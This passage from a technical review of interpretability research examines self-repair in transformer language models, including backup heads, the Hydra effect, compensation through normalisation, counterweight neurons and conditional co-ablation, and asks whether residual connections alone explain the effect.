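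Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same heads again and added the freezing test. On their sentences, the intact model's logit difference was 2.57, and removing the three name movers lowered it to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. With the name movers still removed, freezing the backup heads at their intact outputs lowered the difference by a further 0.57. Without the backup heads' response, removing the name movers would therefore have lowered the difference by 0.85 instead of 0.28, so the response offset about two thirds of the loss.

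The 0.57 is only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backup heads' direct contribution. One possible reason is that other components respond to the backup heads, so freezing those heads causes some further compensation.

The control for this test is noisy. Freezing eight randomly chosen heads caused an average drop of 0.27, with an uncertainty of 0.37, so chance could account for part of the effect. The result was stronger for eight heads that Gong and colleagues selected by how much more their ablation mattered once the name movers were gone. Freezing those caused a drop of 0.90, with an uncertainty of 0.07. The original list of eight may therefore leave out some of the heads that compensate most.

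Gong and colleagues also ablated the name movers and the backup heads together, which did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. For the ten equal components above, that ratio would be exactly 1. A ratio above 1 shows that the heads interact, but the freezing test is needed to show that the interaction is some heads responding to the loss of others.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the response. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, see it as the release of an opposition that was already active in the intact model. Not every behaviour has a known backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits for the concept of animacy from four models and repeated the search that had found them. It found no strong, compact backup in any of the models, although the search could have missed a backup spread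 thinly over many connections.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found a similar response in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, built like DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. On each prompt, they ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They then measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

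"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that ablating a layer usually reduced the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected a reduction at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also remove information that later layers use. In their main example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top token's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

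Only part of the compensation came from other layers taking over the lost function. Many late MLPs lower the logit of the top token in the intact model, and they lowered it less after an attention layer promoting that token was ablated. Other attention layers contributed more to the compensation when the ablated layer was early, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from the MLPs.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If an ablated layer had been adding 2 to the logit, the logit would fall by only about 0.6. The repair was incomplete on average for every attention layer past layer 13.

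At layer 23 in the same experiment, a linear function of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation across prompts. This figure measures how consistently compensation tracked the direct effect. It would be 100% even if later layers restored exactly a tenth of every loss, so it should not be read as the rate of repair.

We also can't assume the 70% figure holds for the rest of the network. Ablating an early attention layer did a lot of damage, but these early layers had almost no direct effect for other layers to restore. The last layers have direct effects, but few layers come after them that could compensate.

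Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 Small developed backup heads because it was trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues tested this explanation and found that the Chinchilla-style model compensated even though it was trained with neither dropout nor stochastic depth. They say this disproves the dropout hypothesis. It does show that dropout isn't necessary, but dropout could still have made the backup heads in GPT-2 Small stronger. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would reward a network for tolerating such failures, but they present no test of this idea.

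### Single heads on ordinary text

Both early studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, a fairly drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda asked whether self-repair also occurs for single heads on ordinary text. They resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B separately on one million tokens of the Pile. They then compared the average change in the correct token's logit with the head's average direct effect. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. These included some heads in the last layer. In this model, no attention or MLP step follows those heads, so only the final normalisation could have compensated.

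Rushing and Nanda repeated the measurements on other Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B, in some cases with less text. A typical head adds little to the correct token's logit on most tokens and a lot on a few. To compare models, they therefore kept only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, or 20,000 tokens per head from a sample of one million.

Many heads in the later layers of all these models showed self-repair on the selected tokens, but the amount differed widely, even between heads in the same layer. The repair was partial on average, so ablating a head still tended to lower the logit.

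Self-repair varies a great deal between tokens, which the averages don't show. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of these heads showed clear self-repair on average, but on single tokens it ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's whole direct effect. In the latter case the model overcorrects. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating the head raises that logit by 0.1, self-repair is 0.6.

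For another of the four heads, the direct effect was often large but had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the rest of the model may compensate for this head almost completely. The results are so scattered that this could be true on average but wrong for most individual tokens.

They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have one clear mechanism or to follow a simple rule, such as all late heads recovering 70% of their direct effect. But some of the noise may come from the ablation method. A replacement output taken from unrelated text removes a different amount of signal each time, and Ahmad and colleagues raise the same objection to zero and mean ablation. McGrath and colleagues also saw large differences between replacements, so they averaged over 15 of them. Ablating a head many times on the same token, with a different replacement each time,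 would show how much of the noise comes from the model rather than the method.

### How the choice of tokens affects the estimate

Keeping only the tokens with the largest direct effects makes sense for studying a head while it performs its function, but the results may not describe the other 98% of tokens.

When one head strongly promotes the correct token, other components usually promote it too. Rushing and Nanda expect the head's output to be well aligned with the rest of the residual stream on such tokens. Removing that output then shortens the stream more than usual, so the final normalisation scales up the remainder more. Components that suppress confident predictions probably also act more strongly on these tokens, so their suppression can weaken more when the head is removed. Both effects would make self-repair larger on the selected tokens than on typical ones.

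Self-repair could, though, be a smaller share of the direct effect on the selected tokens. If the rest of the model can compensate for at most 0.3, it can offset up to 60% of a direct effect of 0.5 but only 15% of a direct effect of 2.

The selection also favours cases in which the head was right, because the direct effect is measured on the token that actually came next. If a head strongly promotes "Paris" but the text continues with "London", the head has no large positive direct effect on the correct token, so this position is left out. The sample therefore cannot show whether the model would also have compensated for the loss of a mistaken contribution. The factual prompts in the Hydra experiments had a similar bias, since they were questions the model could answer.

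Including all tokens causes a different problem when self-repair is expressed as a percentage, because a few extreme values can dominate the average. For example, if a head's direct effect is only 0.01 and ablating it happens to raise the logit by 0.1, self-repair comes to 1,100%. To estimate how much normalisation contributes, Rushing and Nanda therefore select tokens and also clip the percentages to between 0 and 100.

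Capping the values this way can make noise look like repair. Percentages of −200, −50, 50 and 200 average zero, but after capping they become 0, 0, 50 and 100, which average 37.5. Rushing and Nanda warn that both steps matter for the final figures and treat their estimate as rough.

Self-repair also appears in the averages over all one million tokens for Pythia-1B, so selecting the top 2% of tokens cannot have created it. Its typical size remains uncertain. Grouping all tokens by direct effect and reporting self-repair in logits for each group would show whether the top 2% are representative, without dividing by values close to zero.

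## Whether the architecture alone accounts for self-repair

The argument that the architecture explains self-repair is that when a component is removed, residual connections leave other paths open, those paths keep working, and the network therefore repairs itself.

The first premise holds for every residual network, trained or untrained, because deleting one block always leaves half of the paths intact. The second premise can mean two things. If the open paths go on computing what they computed before, the network may be robust, but nothing in it has compensated for the loss. This was the case for the ten equal components in the earlier example, which showed zero self-repair. If the open paths take over the missing component's work, that is self-repair, but the argument is then circular because its conclusion is already contained in the premise.

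Two blocks are enough to show where self-repair comes from. Let x be the input, g₁ what the first block adds and f₂ the function of the second block. Count each term by what it adds to the logit of the correct token, and leave normalisation out for now:

intact: x + g₁ + f₂(x + g₁)

first block removed: x + f₂(x)

The logit changes by −g₁ + f₂(x) − f₂(x + g₁). The change in direct effect is −g₁, which leaves

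self-repair = f₂(x) − f₂(x + g₁)

The term that the residual connection carries past both blocks cancels, leaving only the second block's response to its input. If f₂ adds the same amount with and without g₁, self-repair is zero. If f₂ adds 0.4 less when g₁ is present, self-repair is 0.4. If it adds 0.4 more when g₁ is present, removing g₁ does 0.4 of extra damage. All three outcomes are possible in the same architecture, and which one occurs depends on the function learned in training.

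This fits McGrath and colleagues' finding that repair varies between layers, and Rushing and Nanda's finding that it varies between heads. Open paths are present in all these cases, so they cannot explain the differences.

### Repair by normalisation

One kind of repair requires no change in any later attention or MLP output. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length after the mean is subtracted. Removing a head changes the stream, which changes S to S′.

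*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* derives the effect for a head in the last layer of a model like Pythia, where no other component can respond. Let r be the final stream, ΔH the change in the head's output and u the direction that raises the correct token's logit. Leaving out any constant bias, the logit is

before: (r · u) / S

after: (r · u + ΔH · u) / S′

The first line gives r · u = S · logit. The change in direct effect, measured with the original scaling factor, is ΔDE = (ΔH · u) / S. Substituting both into the second line turns it into (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE), and subtracting the original logit gives

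Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 5, the direct effect changes by −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.05. The first term is 0.25 and the second is −0.525, so the logit falls by 0.275 instead of 0.5, and self-repair is 0.225. In general, self-repair is (S/S′ − 1)(logit + ΔDE).

This repair depends mostly on the size of the whole logit and hardly on the head. With the same scaling factors, a head whose direct effect changes by only −0.1 would get a repair of 0.245, more than twice what it lost. This is one reason why repair measured as a percentage of the direct effect becomes so erratic.

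Whether normalisation helps depends on the direction of the head's output. If the stream has length 10 and the head's output has length 1, zeroing an output that points the same way as the stream shortens the stream to 9, and normalisation then scales up everything left by 11%. If the output is at right angles to the rest of the stream, zeroing it shortens the stream only to 9.95, and the rest grows by 0.5%. If the output points the opposite way, zeroing it lengthens the stream to 11, so normalisation shrinks the rest and makes the damage worse. In the right-angle case, resample ablation would replace the output with an unrelated one of the same length, which would restore the stream's length and leave nothing to rescale.

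In trained models, the outputs of important heads tend to align with the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda ablated a last-layer head of Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Training produces the alignment that makes the architecture's division a useful repair.

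This repair is also limited, because the final normalisation multiplies all logits by the same factor and so cannot change their order. If removing a head leaves the correct token's logit at 4.5 and a rival's at 4.6, a factor of 1.05 raises them to 4.725 and 4.83, which slightly widens the rival's lead. A measure based on logits would show self-repair here, but top-token agreement would not.

This repair does not follow from residual connections. The residual image networks of 2016 could not rescale in this way, but a network without residual connections could if it normalised its last state before the output.

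### Two estimates of its size

Rushing and Nanda attribute "possibly 30%" of self-repair to normalisation, while Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5%. The two figures measure different things, so they do not necessarily conflict.

For the first, Rushing and Nanda took each head's self-repair and subtracted the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLPs. They attributed the remainder to the final scaling factor and divided it by the head's direct effect, using the token selection and capping described earlier. The 30% is therefore a share of the direct effect, although the paper's introduction presents it as a share of the repair. If a model restores half of a head's direct effect and normalisation restores 30% of that direct effect, normalisation accounts for 60% of the repair. Because of the capping, the figure could also mean that normalisation repairs more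 than the whole direct effect on about 30% of tokens and little on the others, a possibility Rushing and Nanda mention.

Ahmad and colleagues asked how much of the change in a single downstream neuron's contribution could come from rescaling. If a neuron contributes E in the intact model and only the scaling factor changes, from S to S′, it will contribute (S/S′)E after the intervention. In half of the cases, the predicted change was in the opposite direction from the measured one.

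| | 30% estimate | 4.5% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A head's output replaced with its output on unrelated text | One or two neurons moved towards, or past, their value for the opposite answer |
| What is rescaled | The whole remaining logit | One neuron's contribution |
| Share of what | The ablated head's direct effect | The change in that neuron's contribution |
| Cases | Many heads, on their top 2% of tokens | Three chosen neurons, 50 pairs of statements per model |

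Both figures could be correct for the same model. Suppose S/S′ is 1.05 and a neuron's contribution moves from −0.1 to 0.1. Rescaling alone would have moved it to −0.105, a shift only 2.5% as large as the observed change and in the opposite direction. The same factor adds 0.225 to the logit in the earlier example because there it acts on the whole sum.

The interventions also affect the stream differently. Moving a neuron to another value deletes nothing and can lengthen the stream. In two of the three models that Ahmad and colleagues checked, the stream lengthened as they strengthened the intervention on true statements, so normalisation weakened every contribution. They expect a deletion to shorten the stream, and say that their check does not apply to deletions. The 4.5% ceiling is therefore not evidence against Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

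### Neurons and heads that oppose less

The remaining repair comes from changes in later components. McGrath and colleagues had found that late MLPs suppress the top token less after an ablation, and Rushing and Nanda traced this effect to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a combined effect of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's response erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

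The neuron must be reacting to the head. If some earlier component caused both the head to add and the neuron to subtract, the neuron would keep subtracting after the head was removed, and there would be no repair.

To find such neurons, they ablated a head just before the last MLP in Pythia-160M. They kept the 2% of tokens on which that MLP repaired most and, for each, picked the neuron that contributed most to the repair. Most of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, although the MLP as a whole usually raised it.

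A few neurons seemed to account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the selected cases. But choosing the best neuron separately for each token exaggerates its role, because the largest of 11,008 changes will be positive even if all of them are noise. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change by small amounts that largely cancel. One could avoid the selection bias by choosing neurons with one replacement output and measuring their repair with another. The most helpful neurons also varied between tokens. In the Pythia-160M test, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens.

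Attention heads can also compensate for removed components by suppressing the correct answer less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes "negative" heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the logits of the tokens they attend to. In the sentences about Mary and John, these heads attend less to the correct name when the name movers are removed, and so suppress it less. The backup heads instead attend more to the name and copy it more strongly. *Copy Suppression* treats these as qualitatively different mechanisms.

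### Counterweights and the dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues argue that one rule covers both. In their view, a later unit always responds in proportion to the strength of the earlier unit's signal, rather than switching on when the earlier unit fails. They see an ablation as only a change in that strength. Showing this requires varying the signal gradually, since a single ablation gives only one data point.

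They used pairs of statements that differ only in the fact asserted, one true and one false, and asked four instruction-tuned models for a verdict. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict's strength. If such a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, let m be the midpoint between the two and Δ = a′ − a. Ahmad and colleagues then set the neuron to

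m − (λ/2) · Δ

and call λ the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At 0 it carries no information about which statement the model has read, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite statement.

Any ablation that sets the neuron to a value v also has a dose, 2(m − v)/Δ. Zeroing a neuron whose two values are 1 and −1 gives a dose of 0, which removes the signal. If its values are 4 and 0, zeroing it gives a dose of −1, which inverts the signal. If they are 10 and 6, the dose is −4, far outside the neuron's range on real statements. Mean and resample ablation have the same problem, because the data determine the dose.

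At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a downstream unit contributed to the verdict. They replaced the unit's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, in an equally altered model, and recorded how much of the gap between the logits for "true" and "false" disappeared. Between λ = −1 and 1, the contribution E roughly followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes at dose 0, and γ is how strongly the core's signal affects that contribution. A unit with negative γ is called a counterweight because the signal reduces its contribution, and one with positive γ is called a relay because it passes the signal on.

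A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B is a clear example of a counterweight, with fitted values own = −0.195 and γ = −0.653. In the intact model it contributes −0.85, against the correct verdict. The fitted line gives −0.20 at dose 0 and +0.46 at dose −1. The intermediate doses show the same response throughout, though the first and last values alone could suggest that the neuron had switched to rescuing the answer.

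Of the 81 downstream units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio depends on how Ahmad and colleagues chose the units, because they looked for ones that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

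The response may not be exactly linear. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a quadratic curve fitted the held-out doses better than a straight line. The responses also levelled off beyond dose −1. For self-repair, however, the slope near the normal dose matters more than the shape of the curve. A true emergency backup would stay at its resting level until most of the signal had gone, but these units had already begun to respond at dose 0.5.

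### The same test on GPT-2 Small

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 Small, with two of the name movers as the core. Ten heads in the known circuit come after these two. Seven of the ten followed the law, all as counterweights, and five of those seven were backup heads. Two other backup heads hardly responded. The remaining head, a negative head, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the strongest negative head.

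The head that responded most strongly to this intervention is the one known for copy suppression. Its slope was −0.886, seven times as steep as the next, and it responded by suppressing the name less. The backup heads' responses were much smaller.

"Counterweight" is a slightly misleading name for a backup head, which need not write against the correct answer. Suppose a head has own = 0.2 and γ = −0.1. It adds 0.1 to the margin in the intact model and 0.2 at dose 0, so it always favors the correct answer, but less while the name movers are active. A head that copies the name and one that suppresses it can therefore both be counterweights. The shared law describes how both respond to the name movers' signal but doesn't show that they have the same mechanism, so the distinction *Copy Suppression* draws between them still holds.

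The slopes are also reflected in the weights. For each unit, Ahmad and colleagues measured how well the core's output direction matches the weights with which the unit reads the residual stream, compared with 2,000 random units in the same layer. Units with a better match tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the four larger models. For the Gemma neuron, the match was 34 standard deviations above the average. Randomly initialised weights would almost never produce such a close match, so a response that already exists before the ablation can still be a product of training.

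The evidence comes from one main task, with the verdict read at one answer position, and one older circuit in a small model. Ahmad and colleagues do not know whether the law extends to other tasks, especially generating longer text. They also go too far in arguing that self-repair has a single explanation, because they accept that normalisation contributes to it under ordinary deletions.

### Conditional co-ablation

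If backups depend on a particular signal, removing the components that supply it should reveal them. Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation to do this. They ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set of heads, and measure how much each ablation changes the model's predictions. The candidate's score is the second effect minus the first.

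If ablating a head has an effect of 0.1 in the intact model and 0.6 after the primary set is removed, the head scores 0.5. A head with an effect of 2 in both cases scores 0, even if it is important. In the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup would look the same as a head that does nothing, so measuring single heads there could not tell them apart.

Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers of GPT-2 Small and ranked the other 141 heads by score. They then measured how often a randomly chosen head from Wang and colleagues' list of eight backup heads ranked above a randomly chosen head not on the list. A random ranking would give 0.5, and their method reached 0.941. The best of the standard attribution methods, which estimate each head's importance in the intact model, reached 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, reached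 0.758. Four of the eight highest-scoring heads were on Wang and colleagues' list.

Another method that needs only the intact model did almost as well, reaching 0.93. It looks for heads whose outputs grow and shrink together with those of the name movers. But when Gong and colleagues removed its eight top-ranked heads along with the name movers, the effect was less similar to removing the known backup heads than when they used the eight heads from conditional co-ablation.

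The most informative test of the argument from architecture replaces the name movers with other heads as the primary set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 most similar to the name movers in how much their removal hurt the task, how far it shifted the predictions and how deep the heads lay. On one set of new prompts, removing the name movers gave a score of 0.944, while removing the matched sets gave an average of 0.397. On a second set of prompts, the scores were 0.934 and 0.405.

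Each of these removals left the same number of paths open and caused similar damage, but the backup heads responded specifically to the loss of the name movers. Open paths and a certain amount of damage are therefore not enough to activate these eight heads. Different heads could have compensated for the other removals, so the test does not rule out self-repair in those cases.

Gong and colleagues also checked whether normalisation could have produced the result. They recorded the scaling factors of every normalisation step in the intact model and kept them fixed during the ablations. With the factors fixed, the score rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backup heads kept about 81% of their growth in effect, while the average for the other heads fell below zero. Normalisation therefore accounts for part of the growth in this circuit, but most of it comes from elsewhere.

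The backup heads' response also grew gradually as Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then all three name movers. This fits a proportional response better than an all-or-nothing one.

It is less certain how far the method generalises. In eleven of twelve tests on other groups of heads and prompt forms, the score correlated positively with the repair that each head carried. The average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the score predicts repair weakly outside the circuit where it did best.

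### Residual connections as a cause of redundancy

The architectural explanation is much more convincing in a weaker form. Residual connections may be necessary for self-repair and may push training towards redundant solutions, even if they do not produce self-repair by themselves.

The claim that self-repair requires residual connections is partly true by definition, because a direct effect has to bypass all later components and only residual connections allow this. In a plain network, only the last layer has a direct effect, so later components have nothing to restore.

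In a looser sense, plain networks can compensate for lost parts too. For example, two units with non-negative outputs a and b can feed a layer that computes a and max(b − a, 0) and adds them. The sum is the larger of a and b. If both are 3, the first term is 3 and the second is 0. If a is then set to zero, the first term becomes 0 and the second becomes 3, so the output is still 3 even though the network has no residual connection.

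Residual connections matter much more when a whole layer is deleted. Later layers can hardly compensate if they no longer receive usable input, as deleting layers from the VGG network showed in 2016. In this case repair requires residual connections, but the layers after the deleted one still have to respond in the right way.

The claim about training is harder to judge. A residual stream lets many layers contribute directly to the same prediction, so several of them could learn overlapping functions. Rushing and Nanda discuss a version of this idea called the iterative inference hypothesis, which is close to the iterative estimation that Greff and colleagues proposed for image networks. Under this hypothesis, the stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. If one head fails to do a task, the resulting error stays in the stream, where a later head can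 detect and reduce it.

If a head responds to work that is still undone, it should contribute less when its own output is already in the residual stream it reads. One experiment tested this by adding a head's output to that stream. One head in GPT-2 Medium did contribute less, and the reduction grew with the amount added. But some heads contributed more, and others showed a mixture of both.

In another experiment, Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began to copy names as well. The two groups seem to respond to the same cue, with the name movers coming first. This explains why removing the name movers could activate the backup heads without any damage signal.

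Rushing and Nanda informally observed that heads attending to the previous token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, which is evidence against the architecture alone explaining self-repair. Both kinds write to the same residual stream as the name movers. If the architecture tended to produce redundancy in every task, they should have backups too, unless some tasks are too basic or use too many resources for several heads to learn them. Gong and colleagues found a weak link between their score and repair in some tests that used induction heads, so this exception may not be general.

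Even if the hypothesis is right, it describes something that networks learn. Residual connections may make it easier to learn, so the architecture could have an indirect role. Measuring that role would require varying the architecture and the training separately.

### The missing controls

The simplest control is an untrained transformer, which has all the residual connections and paths of a trained one but no learned responses. With random output weights centred on zero, f₂(x) − f₂(x + g₁) is as likely to be negative as positive, so self-repair by later heads and MLPs should average zero. Any remaining self-repair should come from normalisation, and it should be small. If a hundred unrelated components of equal size make up the stream, zeroing one would make normalisation scale up the rest by about 0.5%.

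There seems to be no published measurement of self-repair in untrained models. The experiment would take little compute, but because an untrained model makes no useful predictions, one would have to measure the effect on arbitrary tokens. Consistent repair beyond the effect of the rescaling would be strong evidence that the architecture produces self-repair directly.

Measurements during training would show when repair begins, but the closest existing result compares only two late stages. Ahmad and colleagues ran their experiment on the base versions of their four models, before instruction tuning, and the strongest counterweights responded there too, so instruction tuning did not create the response. In Qwen2.5-7B, these units restored 22% to 27% of the lost verdict in the base model but only 9% to 10% in the tuned one. Because both versions come after pre-training, the comparison cannot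 separate the effect of pre-training from that of the architecture.

Pythia's saved checkpoints would allow the full comparison, as they did for Garcia's measurements of swaps. If self-repair depends on learned responses, it should appear only after heads have developed specific functions. It would be especially useful to know whether backup heads appear at the same time as the heads they back up, which would fit several heads learning the same task in parallel, or later, which would suggest that later heads adapt to the earlier ones.

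One could test the architecture's indirect role by training models that differ only in the strength of their residual connections and measuring self-repair for single heads in each. Removing the connections altogether would work less well, since deep plain networks train badly and have no direct effects to restore. The paired models in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, which differ only in where they apply normalisation, are nearly suitable for this test. But that comparison measured the damage from deleting layers, which does not show whether other components compensated.

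The effect of dropout on self-repair also lacks a proper comparison. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, but there is no otherwise identical model trained with dropout to show how much difference it makes. If two such models showed different amounts of self-repair, their residual connections could not explain the difference.
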